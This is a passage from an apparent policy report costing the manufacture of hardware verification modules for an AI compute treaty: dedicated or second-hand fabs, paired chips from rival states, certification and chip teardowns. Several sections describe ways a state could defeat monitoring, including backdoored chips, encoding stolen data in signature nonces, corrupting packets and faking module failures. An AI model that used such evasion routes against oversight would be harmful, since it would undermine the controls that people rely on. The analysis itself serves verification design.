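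| Capital cost | 10 million a year for 10 years | 10 million a year for 5 years | 10 million a year for 20 years | 22 million a year for 10 years | 1.25 million a year for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (smallest new line) | $15 | $30 | $8 | $7 | $120 |
| $2.35 billion (Shenzhen) | $24 | $47 | $12 | $11 | $188 |
| $5 billion | $50 | $100 | $25 | $23 | $400 |
| $8.6 billion (Kumamoto) | $86 | $172 | $43 | $39 | $688 |
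| $11.5 billion (Dresden) | $115 | $230 | $58 | $52 | $920 |

The last column assumes one module per server of eight accelerators, so its $400 per module is still $50 per accelerator. The line's lifetime matters more, because if the agreement collapsed after five years, the governments would have only half used the plant. If the line also made the 20 million modules for accelerators already shipped, the $50 would fall to $42. Borrowing the $5 billion at 5% interest would raise the $50 to $65.

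Running costs are harder to find, since most chipmakers don't publish them for single plants. An exception is the factory in Austin, Texas, that the US foundry SkyWater bought in 2025. SkyWater's *Reportable Segment and Geographic Information* lists $53 million for labour and $64 million for other direct production expenses there in about half a year. That comes to roughly $235 million a year, or $23 per module. This is only a rough estimate, because the factory uses an older, smaller wafer size and a new 28 nm line could cost more or less to run.

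Including the $50 for the plant, each module's chip would cost about $73. That is nearly 70 times the cost of the small security chip from an ordinary foundry and nine times the cost of the link-speed chip. If the plant were as expensive as Dresden's, each chip would cost $138.

This is still small compared with the cost of the accelerators the modules monitor. At 10 million modules a year, a cost of $73 each adds up to 0.4% of the roughly $200 billion that the world spends on accelerators, and $138 each adds up to 0.7%. On the cheapest major accelerator, Amazon's $4,000 Trainium2, a module would add 1.8% or 3.5%, both below Petrie and Aarne's 5% limit under regulation. On a $43,000 B300 it would add less than half a per cent. Governments also spend this kind of money on ordinary chip plants. The European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*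 (2024) announced a subsidy for Dresden that would be more than enough to pay for the whole $5 billion treaty-chip plant.

Nearly all of the $50 pays for machines that stand idle. If the plant could make 40,000 wafers a month, link-speed chips would use under 4% of its capacity and small security chips under 1%. Choosing the smaller chip would therefore save almost nothing on a reserved line, though it saves most of the silicon cost at an ordinary foundry. The owners could sell the idle time, as the owners of the Dresden plant will. The European Commission describes that plant as an open foundry where any customer can place orders. But outside orders would bring in the unfamiliar designs and people that the line was supposed to keep out. Making other devices for the same agreement, such as chips for tamper-proof cameras, would be a better use of the idle time.

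The spare capacity does have some value. If researchers found a flaw that software couldn't fix, a large plant could start replacements for 10 million link-speed chips within two weeks. During a shortage, an ordinary foundry might make the governments wait.

A new plant also takes years to build. TSMC planned to start building its Dresden plant in the second half of 2024 and to start production by the end of 2027, and the European Commission expected it to reach full capacity by 2029. If a plant for treaty chips took as long, and 10 million accelerators shipped each year, about 30 million would ship before the plant made its first chip. A treaty that had to take effect sooner would need to start with chips from another source.

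### A second-hand plant

An old plant can be cheap. SkyWater paid the German chipmaker Infineon $73 million for the Austin factory, plus about $20 million for working capital (SkyWater 2025). The factory came with about 1,000 staff and the capacity to start 400,000 wafers a year, each 200 mm across. SkyWater says the factory's processes range from 130 to 65 nm, so it could make the small security chip but not the link-speed chip. Under Infineon, it was making up to a billion chips a year, according to the trade publication I-Connect007.

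The usual formula gives about 1,050 good small security chips per 200 mm wafer. Ten million chips would take 9,500 wafers, or 2.4% of the factory's capacity. The purchase price, spread over 100 million chips in ten years, comes to 93 cents per chip.

Another buyer might not get that price. SkyWater valued the factory at $112 million more than it paid and recorded the difference as a gain. Infineon also signed a long-term agreement to keep buying chips from the factory, and it might have asked for more from a buyer that didn't want those orders. A treaty body would also have to replace worn-out machines and install its own security. If this cost $500 million, it would add $5 per chip.

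Running the plant is the bigger expense. It would cost $23 per chip at today's spending, or about $14 if the owners kept all the staff but needed only a quarter of the other direct expenses. The total is roughly $15–30 per chip, or $150–300 million a year. This is well under half the cost of the $5 billion plant, and the states could have the existing plant sooner.

An old plant would be harder to trust than a new one, where both sides could watch the machines arrive. The old plant's machines have been in one country for decades, so inspectors from the other side would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with them or their software. The inspectors might insist on replacing the most sensitive machines, which would use up some of the savings.

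### Very small plants

Japanese researchers have tried to get around the minimum size by shrinking the wafer. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes a factory for wafers half an inch across. Each machine is about 30 cm wide and 1.4 m tall, and the factory needs no clean room. The paper puts the investment at a thousandth of a conventional plant's, and the trade journal Nanoindustry puts it at $5–10 million.

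Such a plant can make working chips. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) announced prototypes for spacecraft that Japan's space agency made with a national research institute. But the consultancy Frost & Sullivan notes that the technology has trouble producing finer circuits, which probably rules out 65 nm.

Even if the machines could print at 65 nm, only two small security chips would fit on a half-inch wafer, and the link-speed chip wouldn't fit at all. At 90% yield, making 10 million security chips a year would take 5.6 million wafers. If each line had one exposure machine that printed a layer every minute without stopping, and the chip had 30 layers, a line would finish about 17,500 wafers a year. The states would need over 300 lines, at a total cost of $1.6–3.2 billion, about as much as a small conventional plant.

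Minimal Fab also draws circuits directly on the wafer, without masks. This is useful for prototypes, but it would leave inspectors with no masks to check and lock up between runs. They would have to trust the software that steers the machine, which could draw a different circuit on any wafer. The technology might be more useful for teaching inspectors how chips are made. Japan has revived it to train semiconductor workers, according to Shen in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*.

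### Supervised periods on an ordinary line

A large plant can start a year's supply of chips in a few days, so the governments could rent one for a short time. They would pay a premium for interrupting its other production, and inspectors would watch the plant only while it was making treaty chips.

However, a week's worth of wafers takes ten weeks to make at 65 nm or twelve at 28 nm, and during that time each wafer moves back and forth between machines that also handle other customers' orders. To have the plant to themselves, the governments would have to wait for all the earlier wafers to leave and then keep new ones out until the treaty chips were done. For the small security chip, the plant would turn away other orders for about 21 weeks.

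SkyWater's Austin factory took in $175 million in about 26 weeks, or $6.7 million a week. Paying it at that rate for 21 weeks would cost $143 million, or $14 per chip in a year's supply. A plant the size of Dresden's would earn about $42 million a week at $4,500 a wafer, so emptying it for 26 weeks would cost $1.1 billion, or $108 per link-speed chip. The governments would do better to build a $5 billion plant instead.

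Clearing the plant less often and making three years' supply each time could reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to leave other customers' wafers in the plant and supervise only the treaty wafers. Inspectors would escort the sealed boxes of treaty wafers from machine to machine and check each machine's settings before it started. The table is based on the foundry charging three times its normal price for this supervised production.

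| Arrangement | Small security chip | Link-speed chip |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted wafers at three times the normal price | $3 | $23 |
| Whole plant cleared, once every three years | $5 | $41 |
| Whole plant cleared every year | $14 | $108 |

The inspectors would cost less. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so ten posts for each of two blocs would require about 100 inspectors. Keeping them there all year, at $200,000 each, would cost $20 million, or $2 per module.

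With a three-year stockpile, a flaw discovered late could ruin up to 30 million chips at once. The drawback of escorted production is that the host country has the machines to itself between supervised periods. Inspectors must therefore check the machines again each time, in a building full of other companies' secrets.

### The US Trusted Foundry programme

The United States has more than 20 years of experience buying sensitive chips from a commercial plant under special security. In the 1990s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codes and electronic spying, had its own chip laboratory. By 2003, officials wanted a more modern source. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) describes how Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The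 Trusted Foundry programme followed in 2004, with IBM as the supplier.

The contract was "take or pay", so the government owed IBM money even if it ordered too few chips. The programme received $22 million in 2005, according to the Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006). The department budgeted $41–43 million a year for 2007 to 2009. Funding was $53 million in 2010 and $36 million in 2011, according to the department's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011). The NSA also paid a share, which may have been equal, since the department's plan for 2007 contains what looks like a forgotten drafting note to copy the same figures and label them as NSA support.

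In return, the armed forces and the Pentagon's research agency got custom chips in prototype and production quantities. The budget papers don't give the number of wafers. Some of the money went to maintaining equipment at IBM's plants in Vermont and New York. A $42 million payment spread over 10 million modules a year would come to about $4 per module.

By August 2014 the Pentagon had also accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could make chips. But *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from GAO, the US government's audit office, found that only IBM offered the advanced processes the Pentagon needed. Industry officials reported little use of the other suppliers. GAO counted anything at 90 nm or below as advanced, which would include both illustrative chips. It criticised the Pentagon for planning against tampering and leaks but not against the loss of its only supplier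 of advanced chips.

In October 2014, IBM announced that it was giving up its chip plants. The plants were losing so much money that IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries to take them, according to NSWC Crane's *Naval Surface Warfare Center, Crane Division is serving a lead role* (2017). GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. GAO found no near-term alternative to the plants. The US government allowed the sale with conditions, and according to the Potomac Institute, GlobalFoundries set up a US subsidiary under a special security agreement.

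The Pentagon still relies heavily on GlobalFoundries. *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, by Munoz, reports a 2023 contract worth up to $3.1 billion over ten years, with $17.3 million paid at the start. IBM no longer owns the plants but still helps to secure production. Its latest contract, worth up to $576 million over ten years, pays for a "Trusted" enclave in a commercial manufacturing environment, according to the military communications association AFCEA. GovConWire's *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* (2023) lists surveillance protection, secure infrastructure and programme management among the services. If the government spent the full amount, security would cost $58 million a year, or about $6 per module at the reference demand. This is probably the best available estimate of the cost of guarding a reserved area inside an ordinary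 plant.

To depend less on the factory, the Pentagon also uses an approach it calls quantifiable assurance. It judges chips by evidence from tests and production records, so it can consider plants that lack the special accreditation. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that the Trusted Foundry programme had limited the Pentagon's choice of partners. The National Academies describe the programme and quantifiable assurance as running side by side, without a comprehensive plan to combine them.

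The Pentagon needs small numbers of many different chips, while a treaty would require millions of a single chip, which is much easier for a factory to supply. But the American programme relies on security clearances from one government, which would do little to reassure a rival. The governments would also need to decide in advance what happens if the plant's owner wants to sell. They could, for instance, own the machines themselves or require both sides' consent to a sale.

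## Producing the chip twice, in rival states

Duplicated production means making the chip in two factories, each controlled by a different party to the agreement. One would probably be in China and the other in the United States or an allied country. Rival governments would then not have to agree on a single factory to trust.

The governments could divide the work in three main ways. With split supply, both factories make the same design and each supplies half the modules. With paired chips, every module holds one chip from each factory, so the programme needs 20 million chips a year. Inspectors accept a record only if both chips have signed it. With swapped supply, each side makes the modules that monitor the other side's accelerators.

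### What each version costs

All three versions need a second mask set and a second layout, the drawing that fixes where every transistor and wire goes. Chipmakers rarely publish what a second layout costs, so the table uses assumed costs of $5 million for the small security chip and $15 million for the link-speed chip. Petrie and Aarne allow 10 to 40 person-years for designing a guarantee processor, and half of that work would cost $1.5–6 million at $300,000 a person-year. The link-speed chip also needs expensive licences for its transceivers, the circuits that send and receive fast data. Mask and wafer prices are the same as for a single commercial foundry.

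| | One factory | Split supply | Paired chips | Swapped supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small security chip: masks | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Small security chip: second layout | none | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Small security chip: wafers per year | $10.3 million | $10.3 million | $20.7 million | $10.3 million |
| Small security chip: cost per module, first year | $1.08 | $1.63 | $2.67 | $1.63 |
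| Small security chip: cost per module, later years | $1.03 | $1.03 | $2.07 | $1.03 |
| Link-speed chip: masks | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Link-speed chip: second layout | none | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Link-speed chip: wafers per year | $78 million | $78 million | $156 million | $78 million |
| Link-speed chip: cost per module, first year | $8.01 | $9.71 | $17.53 | $9.71 |
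| Link-speed chip: cost per module, later years | $7.81 | $7.81 | $15.63 | $7.81 |

Split supply adds 55 cents to the cost of each small security chip and $1.70 to each link-speed chip in the first year, and almost nothing after that. Paired chips permanently double the cost of wafers. They also add to the one-time cost of equipping 20 million older accelerators, by $21 million for security chips or $156 million for link-speed chips. Paired link-speed chips, the most expensive combination, cost $175 million in the first year, less than 0.1% of world spending on accelerators.

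Wafers and masks are only part of the bill, and the other costs don't all double.

| Cost | Split supply | Paired chips | Swapped supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | once | once, or twice if the designs are independent | once, or twice if the designs are independent |
| Layout, masks and tests of the first chips | twice | twice | twice |
| Wafers, packaging and routine testing | unchanged | twice | unchanged |
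| Circuit board, casing and installation | unchanged | slightly more | unchanged |

Swapped supply splits production unevenly, so average costs per chip understate the cost of the smaller batch. If China's accelerators are 6% of the total, the American side makes the chips that monitor them, only about 600,000 a year, and China makes the other 9.4 million. In the first year, a mask set for the smaller batch adds 83 cents to each small security chip or $3.33 to each link-speed chip. A mask set at $1.5 million, the top of the price range for 65 nm, would add $2.50. The second layout adds another $8.33 to each small chip or $25 to each link-speed chip. If the design lasts five years, masks and layout together add $1.83 to each small chip or $5.67 to each link-speed chip.

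The 6% figure covers only Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI warns against taking its error ranges for Huawei too literally. The share is closer to 15% if it includes every chip made for the Chinese market. That would raise the smaller batch to 1.5 million a year and cut these extra costs by 60%. Negotiators would also have to decide who monitors accelerators in countries that belong to neither bloc.

### A reserved line on each side

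If each government also wanted its own line that made only treaty chips, they would pay for two plants that stand idle most of the time. Depreciation and operating costs for a $5 billion plant are about $735 million a year. Two would cost $1.47 billion a year, or $147 per module, which is 3.7% of the price of a Trainium2. If the Chinese line cost only as much as SMIC's plant in Shenzhen, the cost per module would be about $120.

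The total cost is nearly the same for all three versions, because even paired link-speed chips would take only 1,450 wafers a month from each line. Under swapped supply, though, each module would cost $1,225 from the line that made 600,000 for Chinese accelerators and $78 from the line that made 9.4 million.

The governments probably do not need two reserved lines. With paired chips, each state can rely on the chip from its own factory and guard that factory however it likes, so it has less need to see inside its rival's. Paired link-speed chips from ordinary foundries cost about $16 per module after the first year, compared with $73 for a single chip from one reserved line. If inspectors escorted the wafers through both factories at three times the normal price, the paired chips would cost about $47 per module.

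### Moving a design to another factory

Engineers use a hardware description language, a kind of program code, to describe what a chip should do. That code can go to any factory unchanged, but almost every later step depends on the manufacturing process.

Software translates the code into logic gates, which it picks from a library of small ready-drawn circuits. Foundries need different libraries because their transistors and their rules for wire width and spacing differ, even at the same node. Memory blocks also have to suit the process, so the engineers replace them. They then arrange the gates and memories on the chip, connect them, check that signals arrive in time, and order masks.

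Circuits that work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros take longer because engineers draw much of them by hand. On the small security chip, these are the random number generator, the sensors that detect voltage attacks, and the fuses or flash cells that store the key. On the link-speed chip, the transceivers are the hardest part. Buyers usually license a transceiver for one process at one foundry, and the supplier may never have made a version for a Chinese foundry.

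The new chips then need a full round of tests. Engineers try them at high and low temperatures and typically run a sample hot for 1,000 hours to find parts that wear out early. A security laboratory also has to attack them again, because an attacker can sometimes work out a key from tiny changes in the power a chip draws, and those changes depend on the layout.

Using two factories also gives inspectors a second layout to check. For each layout, they have to complete the two steps Baker and colleagues describe, confirming that the finished chip matches the layout and that the layout matches the logic design. Rerunning the layout software isn't a dependable way to do the second step, because the software doesn't always give the same result twice. It can also occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for large modern chips, though either treaty chip would need far fewer.

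If the new layout took six to nine months and mass production began almost a year after that, the move would take roughly a year and a half. The two teams could work at the same time, so the agreement wouldn't necessarily start any later. Planning for both factories from the beginning would help. For example, the designers could use only features that both offer and store keys in fuses instead of flash memory, which is harder to move.

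### Products that two foundries have made

Companies have often had one product made at two foundries, usually to secure more supply or a better price. In July 2014 the US chip designer Qualcomm and SMIC announced that SMIC would make some of Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone processors at 28 nm. SMIC had working chips by December, and phones with SMIC-made processors were on the market by August 2015, 13 months after the announcement. This is a close precedent for the link-speed chip, since a Chinese foundry made an American design at the same node. However, the deal came six years before the United States restricted exports to SMIC.

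Apple went further with the A9, the processor in its 2015 iPhones. Samsung made it at 14 nm and TSMC at 16 nm. The two versions did the same job but had different layouts, with a die area of about 96 square millimetres for Samsung's and about 104.5 for TSMC's. After customers reported differences in battery life, Apple said the difference was within 2–3% in normal use. Apple sold tens of millions of these phones, so making one product in two layouts is practical at treaty volumes.

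In 2014, GlobalFoundries dropped its own 14 nm process and licensed Samsung's, so that customers could in principle send the same layout to either company without adapting the design. Graphics cards with chips from GlobalFoundries' 14 nm line went on sale in June 2016, a little over two years after the deal. The companies didn't publish the licence fee. Foundries still make such deals. VSMC, a new foundry in Singapore, is licensing some of its process technology from TSMC, according to I-Connect007.

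Copying the process would be ideal for inspectors, who could compare chips from both factories with one layout. But it's hard to imagine rival states doing this, because one would have to give the other its complete manufacturing recipe. TSMC twice took SMIC to court over stolen trade secrets, and SMIC settled the second case in 2009 for $200 million plus shares.

Second-source arrangements can also end early. In 1982 Intel agreed to let AMD make its processors because IBM wanted two suppliers. Intel later refused to share the design of its 386, and AMD didn't sell its own version until 1991, more than five years after Intel's. A treaty would need to require each side to share every revision of the chip, including urgent security fixes.

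In November 2024, the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics announced that it would use the Chinese foundry Hua Hong to make its 40 nm microcontrollers for customers in China, with production planned by the end of 2025. Microcontrollers contain a small processor and often store keys, so this arrangement may be the best current model for making the small security chip.

### Which processes both sides can run

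Both blocs have plenty of capacity at 65 and 28 nm. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) describes 28 nm and older processes as the core business of SMIC and Hua Hong. Outside China, TSMC, UMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries make 28 nm chips, and most also offer 65 nm.

Published figures rarely separate 65 nm from 28 nm, but they agree fairly well on China's share. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) cites estimates for the 28–65 nm market and for older processes in general. Liang gives a forecast for 28 nm alone in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) contains the only recent forecast with a figure for Taiwan.

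| Measure | Year | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market for 28–65 nm chips | 2020 | 18% | 82% |
| Market for 28–65 nm chips | 2023 | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| Production of chips on all older processes | 2024 | 34% | 66% |
| Foundry capacity at 28 nm (forecast) | 2027 | 31% | 69% |
| Capacity on all older processes (2023 forecast) | 2027 | 33% | 67%, including 42% in Taiwan |

China's share is likely to keep rising. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the expansion in older processes on 300 mm wafers, according to I-Connect007. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, expected China to add almost half of the world's new capacity for older chips over three to five years.

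Both sides could make the treaty chips in existing plants. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) puts SMIC's capacity at 1.117 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month, or roughly 496,000 at 300 mm. The unused 2.7% is about 13,000 300 mm wafers a month, nine times what paired link-speed chips would need from SMIC, though some of this spare capacity is probably on processes unsuitable for these chips. Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* reports that UMC used 79% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, UMC was using 92%.

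Below 28 nm, the two sides are much less equal. SMIC has made 14 nm and 7 nm chips, but US controls limit the machines it can buy to make them. The US CHIPS Act also bars companies that took its subsidies from producing below 28 nm in China for ten years. Taps on the fastest links may need a 16 nm chip, which would be far harder to duplicate than either illustrative chip.

### Export controls, tariffs and purchasing bans

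Stewart (2025), in *Dominance by Design*, told a US congressional commission that American and allied export controls leave chips at 28 nm and above largely unregulated. But the rules also target individual companies, including SMIC, which has been on a US restricted list since 2020 and so needs licences for American machines, parts and technical files. A layout or design file could count as technology. Publishing the design would avoid much of the problem, because the rules generally don't cover published technology. SMIC would still have to keep its own process data confidential.

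The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would make a joint programme considerably harder. It would ban sales of certain chipmaking machines to all of China and restrict sales to particular Chinese companies. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Kim, a sponsor, the ban covers machines for "advanced and legacy chips". The main target is immersion scanners, which print finer patterns by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Foundries generally adopted them at around 45 nm, so a 65 nm line can do without them, but a new 28 nm line in China would probably need at least two, including a backup.

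China might not be able to replace them with its own machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that nobody had confirmed that the leading Chinese immersion scanner was in production use. The restrictions on named companies would also affect the small security chip, since they cover every SMIC and Hua Hong plant, whatever process it runs. The original bill would also have stopped foreign engineers from servicing machines already in those plants, but the sponsors softened this in an April draft.

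The Senate text exempts existing plants in China whose owners are based elsewhere. TSMC's plant in Nanjing and UMC's in Xiamen both make 28 nm chips and might qualify. Chinese inspectors could easily visit either plant, but a Taiwanese company would still run it, which would defeat much of the purpose of producing the chip twice.

The bill's future is uncertain. A House committee approved its version on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that by early December, members of Congress were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and vote before the end of the year. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and the Netherlands, home to the largest scanner maker, ASML, strongly objects. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal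 and Sweden among the countries backing the Dutch. If the bill passes, a president couldn't relax the restrictions without Congress, so the law implementing an AI agreement would need to include an exemption.

Design software is another weak point. According to Stewart, Chinese firms largely depend on foreign design software and ready-made circuit blocks, though some have developed software for older processes. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of American chip-design software to China for several weeks, then allowed them again as part of a trade deal. A similar interruption could delay the Chinese layout or an urgent fix to it.

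Finished chips also face tariffs and purchasing restrictions. The United States charges a 50% tariff on Chinese semiconductors (Thompson Hine, *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation*, 2026), and a further tariff, now set at zero, is due to rise in June 2027. If customs valued the chips at the cost of their silicon, the 50% tariff would add 52 cents to a small security chip and $3.91 to a link-speed chip, many times more than the second mask set adds at full volume. From December 2027, US law will generally forbid federal agencies to buy electronics that contain SMIC chips. China has similar rules, and in 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from the US company Micron. Both paired chips and swapped supply would require governments to put a rival's chips in their most sensitive data centres, so each government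 would have to exempt the modules from its own security rules.

The United States might also object to helping China set up a reserved 28 nm line. The Congressional Research Service cites expert estimates that up to 80% of the technology carries over from one node to the next, so the machines and skills could later help China make more advanced chips. Using a line China already has would largely avoid this objection.

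### What two chips in agreement prove

Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting state could catch backdoors by running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, provided that the suppliers haven't coordinated the backdoors. Their suggestion is for equipment that the inspecting state operates itself. It applies only partly to verification modules, because each module sits in a building owned by the inspected state, whose engineers have far more chances to interfere with it.

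If China wanted to hide a training run, it could put a backdoor in the chips from its own factory. But in a module with paired chips, the American chip wouldn't sign a false record, so China would also have to subvert that chip or feed it false data. Swapped supply creates the same obstacle with only one chip, so the second chip adds little protection against false reports of compliance.

The second chip mainly protects the state under inspection. With swapped supply, an American chip could report a violation that never happened, and China would have no trusted record of its own to dispute it. Pairing the American chip with a Chinese one would provide that record. If the Chinese chip also controls the module's only connection to the outside, it can compare every outgoing record with its own and block anything extra. This makes stealing secrets harder, but a small leak could remain. Many signature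 methods use a new random number for each signature, and a malicious chip could choose that number to encode a few bytes of stolen data in a signature that would still pass the Chinese chip's check.

This protection seems worth an extra $1 or $8 per module, because without it either government might refuse to allow a rival's chip near its AI models.

Split supply gives the weakest assurance. About half the modules in Chinese data centres would come from the Chinese factory, and China could do secret work on the accelerators attached to those. If the governments sent each factory's modules only to the other side, the arrangement would become swapped supply. Split supply mostly helps if one factory stops delivering, because the other would need only about 8,700 more wafers a year to supply everyone, even with link-speed chips. With paired chips, either state could block all new modules by withholding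 its half, and with swapped supply, China could block 94% of them. A year's reserve would reduce either threat.

Two signatures on a record show that both chips reached the same result from the data they received. If both read the same sensor and its data is false, they will sign the same false record. Matching signatures also can't reveal a backdoor that hasn't been activated. A backdoor that makes either state's chips stop signing could disable every module at once, so pairing the chips gives both states a way to sabotage the system.

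A flaw in a shared design would defeat both chips. In 2017 researchers found that software from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys in millions of security chips, even though the software had passed official security certification. Estonia had to replace the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. If both treaty chips used the same faulty method, a state that discovered the flaw first could keep it secret, work out both keys and forge both signatures.

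Two teams could reduce this risk by designing their chips separately, but that would mean paying for a second design, and separate designs still tend to share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Separate treaty designs would also need a very exact specification, or untampered chips would give outputs that differed in trivial details.

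### Failures and false alarms

A module with paired chips stops working when either chip fails. If 2% of chips fail each year, 3.96% of modules do, so 30 million modules in service would need about 1.19 million replacements a year, compared with 600,000 for single-chip modules. The two-out-of-three scheme that Petrie and colleagues suggest would let a module survive one failure and take away each state's veto. It would bring the wafer bill for link-speed chips to about $234 million a year, and the rivals would have to agree on who makes the third chip.

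Failures matter more in large training runs because many accelerators have to work together. At the same 2% rate, a run on 16,384 accelerators would lose a module about once every 26 hours if the modules were single-chip, or about once every 13 hours if they were paired. If each loss stopped the run, this would be a manageable nuisance, since Meta's Llama 3 run on that many accelerators already stopped unexpectedly about every three hours.

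False alarms could be more frequent than failures. Suppose each chip makes one undetected calculation error per million hours, for example because a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory. Across 30 million modules, that would be about 720 errors a day with one chip per module and 1,440 with two. In a two-chip module, each error would make the chips' results differ. Repeating the calculation would resolve almost all of these mismatches, so inspectors would need to visit only the modules where they persisted.

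Link-speed chips have a harder problem, because both must record the same traffic. If each sampled at random on its own, their records would never match, so they would need a shared random choice that neither side controls, as in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. The cables also introduce errors, and standards for 100-gigabit links commonly allow about one wrong bit in a trillion, or one every ten seconds. An error after the point where the signal splits would damage only one chip's copy.

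The module would have to ignore any packet that was damaged on its way to one of the chips, so a dishonest operator could hide data by corrupting one copy of it. Limiting the share of damaged packets would keep this loophole small. With a limit of one in a million, an operator could hide at most 100 kilobits a second on a 100-gigabit link, or about a gigabyte a day.

Governments could let an accelerator keep running for a few days on one signature while technicians replaced a failed module. That would prevent most lost work, but a state could fake failures to gain unmonitored time. A cap on how many modules in a data centre could be awaiting replacement at once would limit this abuse. With 3.96% of modules failing each year and three days to replace each one, only about one in 3,000 should be awaiting replacement at any time, so many more than that at one site would justify an inspection.

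## Design, checking, packaging and installation costs

At 10 million chips a year, masks and wafers cost $1.08 for each small security chip and $8.01 for each link-speed chip. Engineers must also design the chip, laboratories must certify it, inspectors must take samples apart, and technicians must install the finished module in a server. Together these steps probably cost around 40 times as much as the silicon. Companies publish few of the prices, so most of the figures for design, packaging and installation are assumptions.

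### Designing and certifying the chip

The most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies, which puts the average at about $29 million at 65 nm and $51 million at 28 nm. These averages are a poor guide to the cost of designing a treaty chip because they describe complex products, such as phone processors, that need a lot of software.

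Counting engineers' time gives a better estimate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows 10 to 40 person-years for a guarantee processor, which would cost $3–12 million at $300,000 per person-year. The table uses the same rate. Its person-year figures are assumptions, and its layout costs are the ones assumed earlier for a second factory.

| | Small security chip, from an open design | Small security chip, from scratch | Link-speed chip |
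|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design and simulation | $3 million (10 person-years) | $12 million (40) | $18 million (60) |
| Layout, licences and tests of the first chips | $5 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Software that runs on the chip | $3 million (10) | $6 million (20) | $9 million (30) |
| Review by both sides | $6 million (20) | $9 million (30) | $12 million (40) |
| Certification | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
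| Total | $18 million | $33 million | $56 million |
| Per chip over 10 million chips | $1.80 | $3.30 | $5.60 |

Starting from an open design such as OpenTitan saves about $15 million, because the logic, much of the software and many of the tests already exist. It doesn't save the cost of the layout, which is specific to each factory.

Both sides need their own reviewers because a backdoor could be in the agreed design, for example in a ready-made block from another company. Comparing the finished chip with its layout would not reveal the backdoor, because the two would match. Reviewers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit does only what its specification allows. Baker and colleagues describe this as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they think AI could make it cheaper.

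Design costs matter much more in a pilot. Spread over 1,000 modules, they come to $18,000 per small security chip or $56,000 per link-speed chip. Funding so far has been well below the cost of developing a finished chip. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

Certification adds little to the total cost but takes a long time. Laboratories rarely publish their fees, but a reasonable assumption is that certification under FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, costs $100,000–300,000 and takes one to two years. An evaluation at the level of a bank-card chip under Common Criteria, an international scheme, might cost $500,000 to $1 million and take 18 months. China is outside the group of countries that recognise one another's Common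 Criteria certificates and has its own tests for cryptographic products, so a treaty chip would probably go through at least two evaluations. If the governments waited 18 months for certificates before fitting any modules, about 15 million accelerators would ship without modules.

### Taking a chip apart

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the best public evidence on how well inspectors can find changes in a finished chip. Engineers make chips by combining small ready-drawn circuits called cells. One team took the design files of four real chips, which together had 3.4 million cells, and added four cells and replaced six in each file, so that the chips no longer matched their files. A second team then had to find the changes.

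The second team worked from the back of the chip, where the transistors are. They milled away most of the silicon, dissolved the rest with a chemical, and photographed the exposed layer in small tiles with an electron microscope. Software joined the tiles, aligned them with the design file and cut out a picture of each cell. It then checked for circuits where the file showed only empty filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label.

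They found all the added cells, but the replacements were harder to find, especially at 28 nm. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later analysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area scanned | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
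| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Hours per mm² | 16 | 12 | 50 | 37 |
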